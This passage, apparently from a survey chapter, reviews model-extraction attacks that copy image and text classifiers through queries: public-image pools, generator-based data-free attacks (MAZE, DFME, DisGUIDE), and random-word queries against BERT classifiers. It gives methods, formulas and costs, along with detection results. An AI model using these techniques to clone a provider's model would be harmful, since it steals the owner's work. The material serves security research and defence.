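Orekondy and colleagues attacked a service that returned the characteristics of each face in an image. It returned no information about images without faces, so they used photographs of celebrities and faces cropped from OpenImages. They picked queries at random and sent up to 30,000, which cost about $30. To test the surrogates, they sent the service about 5,000 images from each source and checked its answers by hand. The surrogates were 76% to 82% as accurate as the service.

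The more varied OpenImages faces worked better than the celebrity photographs, producing surrogates that reached 82% on both test sets. This was a practical test of copying a paid service with public data, but not of using unrelated images.

### Public images against noise

The mechanism also suggests why photographs should be better queries than random pixels. Noise contains few of the shapes and textures that a classifier uses to tell real images apart, so the classifier's answers to noise reveal little about how it combines those features. When Orekondy and colleagues tried Tramèr and colleagues' earlier approach on their own victim models, the surrogates did no better than guessing.

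Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference for victims that returned only hard labels. Their attack, later known as ActiveThief, follows the usual rounds of querying and retraining but takes every query from a public collection. The first batch is random. After each round, the surrogate labels the rest of the collection, and a selection rule uses those labels to choose the next queries.

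With 30,000 public images as queries, about 30% of those available to the attacker, test agreement on image tasks averaged 4.70 times that with uniform noise. On text tasks, where the public data were Wikipedia articles, it was 2.11 times as high.

These ratios don't measure how good the copies were. A 4.70-fold improvement would mean 47% agreement if noise gave 10%, but 94% if noise gave 20%. Pal and colleagues also selected their natural images carefully, so the comparison combines the benefits of natural images and careful selection. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiments, random photographs worked well and an adaptive selection policy usually added little, which suggests that the natural images matter more.

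*Marich* (2023) is a later attack that also uses public data. It is designed to use few queries to produce a surrogate whose answers have the same distribution as the victim's.

### Where the attack gets weaker

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category. They got similar results for objects and birds, where the surrogates recovered 97% and 91% of the victims' accuracy, but the retinal surrogate recovered only 75%. The attack also worked well on two victims they added. A traffic-sign surrogate was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for its victim, and a CIFAR-10 surrogate was 88.2% accurate, compared with 94.6%.

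They then replaced the last two victims with smaller networks that had no pretraining, using designs from Juuti and colleagues' experiments. The surrogates were still pretrained.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
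| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

The shared-features explanation would predict this drop. A network trained only on traffic signs may respond to a photograph of a dog in ways that have little to do with how it recognises signs. But the new victims also had far fewer layers and used a different training algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the lack of pretraining.

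Hard labels weakened the attack too, by very different amounts:

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate, soft labels | Surrogate, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retinal scans | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The victim's number of classes can't fully explain how much hard labels hurt the attacker. Atli and colleagues conclude that they hurt more when the victim has many classes, and the surrogates of the two victims with the most classes had the largest drops. But the CIFAR-10 surrogate lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign surrogate lost less than one point with 43.

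The soft-label results in this table also differ from those in the paper's first set of experiments. The bird surrogate's accuracy was 70.9% in the first set and is 54.8% in this table, while the CIFAR-10 surrogate's was 88.2% and is now 71.1%. The victim models were the same, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The comparison between soft and hard labels may still be fair, but the exact accuracies are unreliable.

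The variety of the pool also matters. When Atli and colleagues used retinal scans as queries against the other four victims, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Retinal scans are natural images, but they all look much alike, so they can reveal only a few of the features that a bird or traffic-sign classifier uses.

Even a varied pool of images can provide few examples of some classes. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled relatively few of the ImageNet photographs as deer or horses, and the surrogate fell furthest behind the victim on these classes. It recognised 79% of horses, while the victim recognised 96%. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send more photographs that the victim assigns to the rare classes. Correia-Silva and colleagues had tried to balance their classes by discarding images instead, but this removed more than 40% of their data and didn't help.

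### Filtering out unrelated images

Unrelated photographs also give the operator a way to detect the attack. Atli and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate images like the victim's training data from ImageNet photographs. For the traffic-sign and retinal victims, it caught 99% of the attacker's queries and accepted 99% of genuine ones. For the bird classifier, it caught 93% of the attacker's queries and wrongly rejected about 7% of genuine ones. The detector worked almost as well against OpenImages photographs, which it hadn't seen in training.

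The filter worked poorly for the object classifier, catching 63% of the attacker's queries and accepting only 56% of genuine ones, because that victim's training data was too similar to ImageNet. It fails in the same way for any victim if the attacker collects unlabelled images of the right kind, such as bird photographs for a bird classifier. Atli and colleagues think a realistic attacker would often know the victim's task and could find such images, and that the filter could not distinguish this attacker's queries from an ordinary customer's.

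## Can a trained generator replace real data?

An attacker who can't find suitable photographs can train a neural network, called a generator, to make the queries. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the attacker adjusts it during the attack so that its images expose mistakes in the surrogate. The first attacks of this kind copied classifiers of small colour photographs to within 2 to 8 percentage points of the victim's accuracy. They used no real images, but they needed 20 to 30 million queries.

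Two groups developed the method at about the same time. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) described it in *MAZE*, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) described it in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, whose attack is usually called DFME.

Truong and colleagues first tested how much the attacker's images had to resemble the victim's training data. Their victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. The house-number and digit sets were also narrow in content, so these results don't contradict the good results with ImageNet photographs.

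### A game between two networks

Call the victim V, the surrogate S and the generator G. The generator turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and the attacker tries to solve

min over S, max over G: E_z[ L(V(G(z)), S(G(z))) ]

L measures how far apart the two models' answers are, and E_z is the average over many draws of z. The attacker adjusts the generator to make this average larger and the surrogate to make it smaller.

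The attacker alternates between training the generator and training the surrogate. In each round of DFME, the attacker makes a batch of 256 images and uses it to adjust the generator once, then makes five new batches and trains the surrogate on the victim's answers to them. The rounds continue until the query budget runs out.

In the earlier example, with the victim's threshold at 0.500 and the surrogate's at 0.505, a perfect generator would produce only numbers between the two. After the surrogate learned from them, the generator would have to produce other inputs on which the two models disagree.

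The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator makes fake images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN's generator has a fixed target, the real images, whereas in data-free extraction the target keeps changing as the surrogate corrects the mistakes that the generator finds.

The formula does not involve real data. A generator could do well by finding disagreements on images that no customer would ever send, much like the learner in Freund and colleagues' guessing game that asked about only one of the two labels. Only experiments can show whether the surrogate also improves on real photographs.

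### Why the generator needs the victim's gradient

Training the surrogate is straightforward because the victim's answer to an image doesn't depend on the surrogate's weights. The attacker stores the answer and adjusts the surrogate to match it.

The generator is harder to train because changing an image can change both models' answers. Suppose the victim gives an image a 70% probability of being a cat and the surrogate gives it 60%. Slightly brightening one pixel raises the surrogate's probability to 61%. The disagreement shrinks to 9 points if the victim's probability stays at 70%, but grows to 12 if it rises to 73%. The attacker can calculate how the surrogate will respond, but can't do the same for the victim without access to its internals.

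The missing information is the victim's gradient, a list of how quickly its answer changes with each pixel value. Some services return this gradient to explain their predictions, and *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack that uses it directly to train the generator.

MAZE and DFME estimate the gradient from ordinary answers. The attacker sends an image x, then sends it again after moving it a tiny distance ε in a random direction u, and calculates how much the disagreement changed. With m random directions, the estimate is

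(1/m) Σ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε · uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072. Both groups set ε to 0.001.

Suppose an image has two pixels. Brightening the first raises the disagreement at a rate of 1, and brightening the second has no effect, so the true gradient is (1, 0). The attacker first takes a step of 0.001 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the disagreement rises from 0.3000 to 0.3006. The slope is therefore 0.6, and the estimate is 2 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96). The direction (0.8, −0.6) has a slope of 0.8 and gives (1.28, −0.96). The average of the two estimates is exactly the true gradient, (1, 0), because the two directions are at right angles and a two-pixel image has no third direction at right angles to both.

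Computing the exact gradient for a real image would take thousands of directions. With a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the estimate is typically about 89 degrees away from the true gradient. However, it always points in a direction that increases the disagreement, because the formula reverses the direction if the slope is negative.

Both attacks estimate the gradient only for the image, because estimating it for the generator's millions of weights would take far more queries. The attacker owns the generator, so they can calculate exactly how each weight affects the image and then use the chain rule to get the gradient for the weights.

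### What the estimates cost

An image that trains the surrogate costs one query. An image that trains the generator costs m + 1 queries, one for the image itself and one for each shifted copy. If each round has N_G generator steps and N_S surrogate steps, with B images in each, it uses

B × (N_G(m + 1) + N_S)

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used batches of 128 images, one generator step with m = 10, and five surrogate steps. Each round therefore took 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, and 1,408 of them went into training the generator. Their budget of 30 million queries paid for about 14,600 rounds. If the generator had needed no queries, the same number of rounds would have taken about 9.4 million.

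Truong and colleagues estimated each generator gradient from one direction (m = 1), so only two sevenths of their queries went into training the generator. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one or three directions, and 20 million with ten. Updating the generator more often helped more than making each update more precise.

The sign of the estimate still had to be right. Reversing it at random half the time kept the surrogate from ever getting above 20%.

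Kariyappa and colleagues found that the best number of directions, m, depended on the task. At reduced query budgets, fewer directions worked better for clothing and house numbers, but five worked best for traffic signs and ten for CIFAR-10. Repeating the attack with the victim's true gradient, which a real attacker wouldn't have, raised accuracy by only 3.8% on average at the reduced budgets and made almost no difference at 30 million queries. The main drawback of estimating the gradient is therefore the number of queries it uses, and errors in the estimate matter much less.

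### What MAZE and DFME achieved

Both attacks used soft labels and surrogates that started with random weights.

| Attack | Images the victim classified | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Clothing | 30 million | 91.0% | 82.9% |
| MAZE | House numbers | 30 million | 95.3% | 94.3% |
| MAZE | Traffic signs | 30 million | 97.4% | 88.3% |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
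| DFME | House numbers | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |

House numbers are a weak test, since surrogates trained on random noise still reached 78% to 84% accuracy on them. CIFAR-10 is a better test because the surrogate learned nothing from noise there. Kariyappa and colleagues also report that MAZE beat Knockoff Nets and Jacobian-based augmentation on most of these victims, although it made far more queries.

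MAZE trains the surrogate on old queries as well as new ones, a technique called experience replay. This keeps the surrogate accurate on earlier queries as the generator changes. It requires no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average.

DFME's main improvement was a different measure of disagreement between the two models. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Its slope nearly vanishes when the models almost agree, so the generator gets little guidance late in the attack. Truong and colleagues instead added up the differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. Their surrogate reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with this measure, compared with 76.7% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

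The victim returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. Suppose the logits are 2, 0 and −2. The victim returns 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, whose logarithms are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Each is 2.14 too low, so subtracting their average, −2.14, restores the original logits. This works because the logits of the tested networks averaged almost exactly zero. Without the correction, the extracted model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.2%.

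Truong and colleagues couldn't reproduce MAZE's result. Their version of the attack reached only 45.6% on CIFAR-10, and Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. Truong and colleagues used a larger victim model and 10 million fewer queries, but those differences seem too small to explain the 44-point gap. DFME's own figure seems more reliable, since *MisGUIDE* (2024), which tests a defence against these attacks, reports 88.4% for DFME with the defence off.

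Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets leave out the queries needed to tune the attack, and that its accuracy may be sensitive to the settings.

### Making images with the surrogate alone

In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) avoided using the victim's gradient. They reasoned that once the surrogate resembles the victim, the surrogate's gradient can guide the search for new images. Their attack alternates between training the surrogate on the victim's outputs and using the surrogate to make the next set of images.

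They tried two ways of making images. The first trains a generator to produce images that the surrogate confidently assigns to a chosen class. In the second, which uses no generator, the attacker picks a random set of probabilities, such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% ship, and adjusts an image of random noise for 30 steps so that the surrogate's output approaches them. Either way, the attacker knows roughly what the surrogate will output, and the victim's output shows whether the surrogate's is correct.

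The table compares both methods with real images from another public dataset.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Other real images | Generator | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 74.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| House numbers, ResNet-34 | 95.9% | 82.0% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.1% | 48.7% | 33.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 91.9% | 38.6% | 12.7% | 80.8% |
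| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 99.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 95.7% | 59.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The generator failed on CIFAR-10, probably because of mode collapse, in which a generator makes only a few kinds of image. Direct search can't collapse this way because it makes each image separately.

Real images worked better than synthetic ones for copying a classifier of handwritten digits. The attacker sent the classifier pictures of Japanese characters, which are also handwritten and the same size, and the surrogate came within 0.2 points of the victim. Yuan and colleagues conclude that auxiliary images are useful if they represent the victim's task well and the attacker can get them. The character dataset contains 70,000 images, while the synthetic attack used about 120 million queries.

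Part of the seven-point gap may come from how the surrogate was trained. With a ResNet-18 in place of the small surrogate, the synthetic images gave 98.1% accuracy. Accuracy also rose from 92.0% to 96.7% when the victim rounded its probabilities to two decimals, although rounding removes information. A difference of several points between single runs of this attack may therefore not be meaningful.

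The attack on CIFAR-10 took about 750 million queries, over 37 times as many as DFME. Yuan and colleagues put the cost at $187,500 and argue that this is cheaper than hiring experts and collecting data. That may be true for a large commercial model, but it seems very unlikely for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

An attacker without real images also has to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues found that the final surrogate was less accurate than the best one during the attack by an average of only 0.79 points with direct search and 1.53 points with a generator. Nguyen and colleagues described more instability in 2025, but the attacks differ and Yuan and colleagues' budgets were very large.

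Their synthetic images were unrecognisable to people, but they report that the images scored higher than the auxiliary ones for quality and variety, on measures computed from the victim's responses. Those measures are doubtful because the paper's table gives identical scores for the synthetic images of house numbers and of CIFAR-10 objects. Juuti and colleagues' detector, which had flagged Jacobian-based augmentation after 120 queries, flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images.

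### When the victim returns only labels

Finite differences depend on small changes in the victim's probabilities. If the victim returns only its top class, moving an image by 0.001 almost never changes the answer, so the estimated slope is almost always zero. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) adapted DFME to hard labels and tried two training losses. The better one reached 68.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.1% with soft labels.

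Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, removed the victim from the generator's training. Their attack, DFMS-HL, trains the generator as part of a GAN, so a discriminator pushes its images towards a collection of example images. A second term in the generator's loss keeps the classes balanced. For each batch, the attacker averages the surrogate's probabilities for every class, giving α₁ to α_K, and minimises

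Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

With ten classes, this sum is 0 if every image falls confidently into the same class and −2.3 if the batch is spread evenly. Balance matters more with hard labels because a hard label contains no information about the classes that came second or third. Adding this term raised accuracy by about 6%.

In the version called data-free, the example images were 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of randomly placed triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. With about 8 million queries, the surrogate reached 84.5% accuracy against a CIFAR-10 victim whose own accuracy was 95.6%. An earlier hard-label method used 4 billion queries and reached 50.2% against a similar victim.

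Neither this generator nor *ES Attack* searches for disagreements. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) reports that training a generator only to cover all the classes gives results comparable to the best earlier attacks, with much less computation. Variety may therefore explain much of the success that MAZE and DFME attributed to the game between the two networks.

### Two surrogates instead of one

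An attacker who trains two surrogates can continue the search for disagreements without the victim. Beetham and colleagues train the generator to make images on which the two surrogates disagree, and so does *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023). The attacker owns both surrogates, so the gradients are exact and require no queries.

The method relies on the triangle inequality. For any image x,

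|S₁(x) − S₂(x)| ≤ |S₁(x) − V(x)| + |S₂(x) − V(x)|

If one surrogate assigns an image an 80% probability of being a cat and the other assigns 50%, at least one of them must differ from the victim by 15 points or more. But the surrogates can also agree when both are wrong. If both assign 80% and the victim assigns 20%, their disagreement is zero, so the generator isn't rewarded for producing that image. Two surrogates trained on the same answers from the victim may well share some mistakes.

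Beetham and colleagues nevertheless found that two surrogates approximated the victim's gradient better than DFME's finite differences did. The attack also needs only five sevenths as many queries as DFME for the same number of rounds, because it doesn't query the victim to train the generator, which takes two sevenths of DFME's queries. The table shows their results with 2 million queries for the first three victims and 20 million for the last two.

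| Victim | Victim's accuracy | DFME, soft labels | Two surrogates, soft labels | DFME, hard labels | Two surrogates, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 93.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 97.2% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 85.7% | 93.2% |
| House numbers | 96.2% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 91.3% | 68.4% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.9% | 9.8% |

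Some of the improvement may come from averaging the two surrogates' answers at the end, which usually raises accuracy by itself. The comparison with Sanyal and colleagues' attack is also uncertain. Beetham and colleagues ran its soft-label version on CIFAR-10 and reported 88.5% in their main table but 83.0% in their supplement. Sanyal and colleagues had reported 91.2%, and two surrogates have no real advantage over that figure.

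With hard labels, the two approaches worked best together. Beetham and colleagues took a surrogate trained with DFMS-HL, added a second surrogate and a new generator, and continued training for another million queries. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.6% to 85.1%. Looking for disagreements does seem to help, at least once the surrogate can classify fairly well.

They also tested an attacker who doesn't know how many classes the victim has. The surrogate starts with the classes it has seen and gains a new output whenever the victim returns an unfamiliar label. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the surrogate reached 75.0%.

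DisGUIDE combines two surrogates with Sanyal and colleagues' class balancing and MAZE's experience replay. The surrogates receive the same images and answers and differ only in their random starting weights. Rosenthal and colleagues report that DisGUIDE raised CIFAR-10 accuracy over the previous best by 2.78% with soft labels and 3.42% with hard labels, and matched the earlier accuracies with about 65% and 50% fewer queries, respectively. In *MisGUIDE*'s tests, DisGUIDE reached 94.2% accuracy with soft labels and 87.5% with hard labels, but only 24.3% and 27.3% when the victim used that paper's defence.

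DisGUIDE's largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with hard labels. Rosenthal and colleagues report an improvement of 18.48% over the previous best of 43.6%, which would put DisGUIDE at about 62%. Beetham and colleagues' surrogates had reached only 9.8% in a similar test with a larger victim. They noted that their generator's loss did nothing to spread the images evenly across classes, so DisGUIDE's class balancing probably explains much of the difference.

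These surrogates can be very good for preparing further attacks. Beetham and colleagues used the surrogate to choose small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. With soft labels, 91.0% of the altered photographs fooled the victim, compared with 55.0% when they used a separate model trained on the victim's own training data. They attribute the higher rate to the millions of queries, which brought the surrogate's gradients closer to the victim's.

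Later attacks are designed to use even fewer queries. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes an attack called IDEAL, which is designed for small query budgets and sends the generated images that the surrogate classifies most confidently. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) attributes the high query counts of earlier attacks to the competition between generator and surrogate, and proposes a cooperative game for hard labels.

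### When a pretrained generator stops being data-free

An attacker can also train the generator on public images before sending any queries. Sanyal and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100 photographs from either 10 or 40 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10. The table shows the results against the same CIFAR-10 victim.

| Images used to pretrain the generator | Surrogate's accuracy, hard labels | Surrogate's accuracy, soft labels |
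|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| 10 classes from CIFAR-100 | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| 40 classes from CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 94.0% |

Real photographs of only ten kinds of object were hardly better than drawn shapes. Other narrow collections of real images were also of little use in a separate test with hard labels, where house numbers gave 84.8% accuracy and celebrity faces 85.8%. The 40 classes raised hard-label accuracy by 7.6 points over shapes.

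The difference was much larger for a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.5% accuracy. Pretraining on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a surrogate with 72.8% accuracy, while pretraining on shapes gave one with 43.6%.

Sanyal and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 classes as unrelated to CIFAR-10, but Truong and colleagues point out that both datasets come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs. The generator could therefore learn what such photographs look like even if it never saw an object from a CIFAR-10 class. The attack also sends some of the example images to the victim unaltered, to help the surrogate early in training. When those images are real photographs, the attack uses natural as well as synthesized queries.

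Beetham and colleagues object even to the drawn shapes, arguing that a truly data-free attack can't use a prepared dataset. Strictly speaking, they are right, because the generator learns about edges and plain backgrounds from the shapes. But a short program can draw the shapes for any victim, so the attacker doesn't have to find or collect anything. Pretraining on photographs makes the attack depend on whether suitable photographs exist, a dependence that data-free extraction is supposed to avoid.

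A small amount of real data can greatly reduce the number of queries a generator needs. In what they describe as a partial-data attack, Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE 100 images from the victim's training set, about 0.2% of the total, and added a GAN loss that pushed the generator's images towards them. The number of queries needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy fell from 30 million to 1.25 million for traffic signs and from 30 million to 10 million for CIFAR-10. The generated images also began to resemble garments, signs and cars.

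Images made without such help don't look like the victim's training data, as Rosenthal (2023) states in *DisGUIDE*, a poster about the attack of the same name. The surrogates must therefore be learning from patterns that people don't recognise as objects, perhaps just as a surrogate can learn to recognise herons from images of lamp posts.

A public diffusion model usually has much more extensive pretraining, on an enormous number of real pictures. It generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. An attacker who knows the victim's classes could use one to generate thousands of pictures of a class such as herons. These would be synthesized queries, since the attacker starts from no particular photograph, but they would draw on far more real data than most query pools contain. The attack would be data-free only in the sense that the attacker didn't store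 the photographs.

Generated images can still be worse than a small number of the right real ones, as they were in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10.

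## Why can nonsensical sentences copy a text classifier?

An attacker can copy a text classifier by sending it random strings of words, although random pixels usually fail against image classifiers. In one of the attacks that Krishna and colleagues reported in 2019, the victim classified sentences as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy. A surrogate trained only on the victim's answers to nonsense was 90.1% accurate on real sentences.

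### The victims and the queries

All the victims started from BERT, a public language model. BERT converts each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on both the word and its context. It learned this by predicting hidden words in a large amount of ordinary text. To build a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and briefly trains the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tuned the same version of BERT on the victim's answers, so the two models had nearly identical weights before fine-tuning.

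The victims performed four tasks, each named after its training dataset:

- SST2: decide whether a sentence is positive or negative.
- MNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- SQuAD: answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph.
- BoolQ: answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

For the first two tasks, Krishna and colleagues made random sentences by drawing words with equal probability from the 10,000 most common in a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the other two, they made random paragraphs by drawing words from the full vocabulary in proportion to how often each appears in Wikipedia.

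The alternative was to send real Wikipedia text. For SST2 and MNLI, the attackers replaced every rare word in the sentences with a random common one, which made many of these queries augmented rather than strictly natural. The victim model rated one of them, "The hamlet was established in Light", 99.99% positive.

A simple rule for each task produced the rest of the query. For MNLI, the second sentence was a copy of the first with three words replaced at random. For SQuAD, the question was 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, preceded by a word such as "what" or "how" and followed by a question mark. One question about a random paragraph was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The victim model returned "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap".

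### How good the copies were

In the table, 1× means as many queries as the victim had training examples. The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. The other scores are accuracies. The last column is test agreement.

| Task (queries at 1×) | Victim | Queries | 0.1× | 1× | 10× | Agreement at 1× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (67,349) | 93.1 | Random words | 75.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
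| SST2 | 93.1 | Wikipedia | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| MNLI (392,702) | 85.8 | Random words | 59.1 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MNLI | 85.8 | Wikipedia | 68.0 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| SQuAD (87,599) | 90.6 | Random words | 60.6 | 79.1 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| SQuAD | 90.6 | Wikipedia | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ (9,427) | 76.1 | Wikipedia | 62.1 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |

Wikipedia text always did better, but on SST2 and MNLI its lead was small once the attacker had sent enough queries. On SST2, the lead fell from 13.7 points at a 0.1× query budget to 1.3 points at 1×.

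BoolQ was much harder to copy. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, and at 1× the surrogate recovered about a third of the victim's improvement over that baseline. With 50 times as many queries, it scored 72.7%, recovering about three quarters of the improvement. Training on random words failed completely. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no may contain too little information for such a complex task, or that the victim was too inaccurate.

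Real labelled data were still far more efficient for MNLI. A model trained on a tenth of the real examples reached 81.9%, higher than any surrogate, even those trained on 100 times as many queries.

### What is lost without word order and meaning

When the attacker replaced Wikipedia text with random words at a 1× query budget, the copied model's score fell by 7.0 points on SQuAD, compared with 1.3 on SST2 and 1.5 on MNLI.

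In sentiment classification, words such as "dreadful" and "charming" suggest a sentiment in almost any order, so a scrambled sentence can still show how the victim model responds to them. Word order does matter in phrases like "not bad", which may account for some of the remaining gap.

For MNLI, the choice of pairs mattered more than whether the sentences made sense. Krishna and colleagues tried several ways of pairing Wikipedia sentences:

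| Second sentence | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another Wikipedia sentence | 52.0% |
| The first sentence with its words shuffled | 56.1% |
| The first sentence with one word replaced | 72.8% |
| The first sentence with three words replaced | 76.0% |

Two unrelated sentences share few words, and the victim almost always labelled such pairs neutral or contradictory. When the second sentence was a shuffled copy of the first, the victim usually labelled the pair an entailment. Copying the first sentence and replacing a few words produced a more even mix, so the surrogate had examples of all three labels. This worked about equally well when the sentences were random words, which explains why accuracy on MNLI fell so little. Random words from MNLI's own vocabulary reached 78.1%, slightly more than the main Wikipedia attack, though an attacker without the dataset wouldn't have that vocabulary.

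The same rule probably also limits the attack. Real MNLI pairs can express the same idea in different words, but replacing three words at random almost never produces a paraphrase. This may be why even the Wikipedia surrogates stayed at least six points below the victim.

For SQuAD, the researchers changed one part of the data at a time. Exact match is the share of answers that are correct word for word.

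| Paragraphs | Questions | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Real | 83.9% |
| SQuAD | Random words from the paragraph | 78.1% |
| Wikipedia | Random words from the paragraph | 77.1% |
| Random words, Wikipedia's word frequencies | Random words from the paragraph | 70.9% |
| Random words, all equally likely | Random words from the paragraph | 63.4% |

Replacing SQuAD's paragraphs with other Wikipedia paragraphs lowered the F1 score by only one point. Scrambling the paragraphs lowered it by about six, and making rare words as frequent as common ones lowered it by another seven or eight. Removing the question word and question mark also lowered it, from 86.1 to 81.7 with Wikipedia paragraphs and from 79.1 to 71.0 with random ones.

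A surrogate trained on scrambled paragraphs probably learns poorly where an answer begins and ends. In ordinary text, the answer is often a complete unit, such as a name or a date, but a string like "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap" has no natural place for an answer to begin or end. The main scores fit this explanation. The random-word surrogate was 15.4 points below the victim on exact match but only 11.5 points below it on F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that is a few words too long or too short.

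### Which nonsense is useful

A victim's answer to nonsense can depend on the random seed used in its training. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims on the same data with different seeds and compared their answers. The average F1 score between two victims was 90.4 on real questions that they hadn't trained on, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random queries.

When all five victims give the same answer, that answer is more likely to reflect the data they trained on. When they disagree, the surrogate may be learning one victim's quirks. The researchers therefore ranked the queries by how well the victims agreed and trained surrogates on the top and bottom of the ranking. Surrogates trained on high-agreement queries consistently beat those trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries. Those trained on low-agreement queries did much worse, especially when the query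 sets were small.

A real attacker can't easily use this ranking, since it requires several versions of the victim and the answers to a large pool of queries. Krishna and colleagues suggest measuring agreement between several surrogates instead, but they didn't test this.

The surrogates also copied the victim better on real questions than on new nonsense. On new queries of the kind each had trained on, the Wikipedia surrogate's agreement with the victim was 59.2 F1 and the random-word surrogate's was 50.5, only 6 and 9 points above the agreement between two separately trained victims. The surrogates therefore learned the task without becoming close copies of the victim on all inputs.

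People couldn't make much sense of even the best queries. Three volunteers answered 20 random-word questions on which all five victims had agreed, and matched the victims' answer exactly 22% of the time. Another three did the same for Wikipedia queries and matched it 23% of the time. On real SQuAD questions, volunteers gave the correct answer 77% of the time. In interviews, the volunteers said they looked for words shared by the question and the paragraph, then picked a nearby name or thing. This explains some of the victims' answers, but most remained unexplained. Human teachers had similar trouble with Baum and Lang's blurred digits.

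Random words became much less useful when the victim could return "no answer". Krishna and colleagues attacked a victim trained on SQuAD 2.0, in which a third of the questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph. The victim returned "no answer" for 97.2% of random-word queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries. On questions that did have an answer, the surrogate trained on random words scored 26.6 F1, the one trained on Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, and the victim scored 82.1. An attacker could discard most of the unanswered queries before training, but would still have paid for them.

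### The surrogate's head start

Pretraining on ordinary text gives the surrogate much of what it can't learn from random queries. To measure how much this helps, Krishna and colleagues attacked the same SQuAD victim with different surrogates. One was XLNet, a pretrained language model that outperformed BERT on many tasks. Another was QANet, a question-answering network that they trained from scratch, with and without GloVe, a public set of word vectors in which related words have similar values.

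| Surrogate | Real questions, true answers | Wikipedia queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| BERT | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| QANet with GloVe | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
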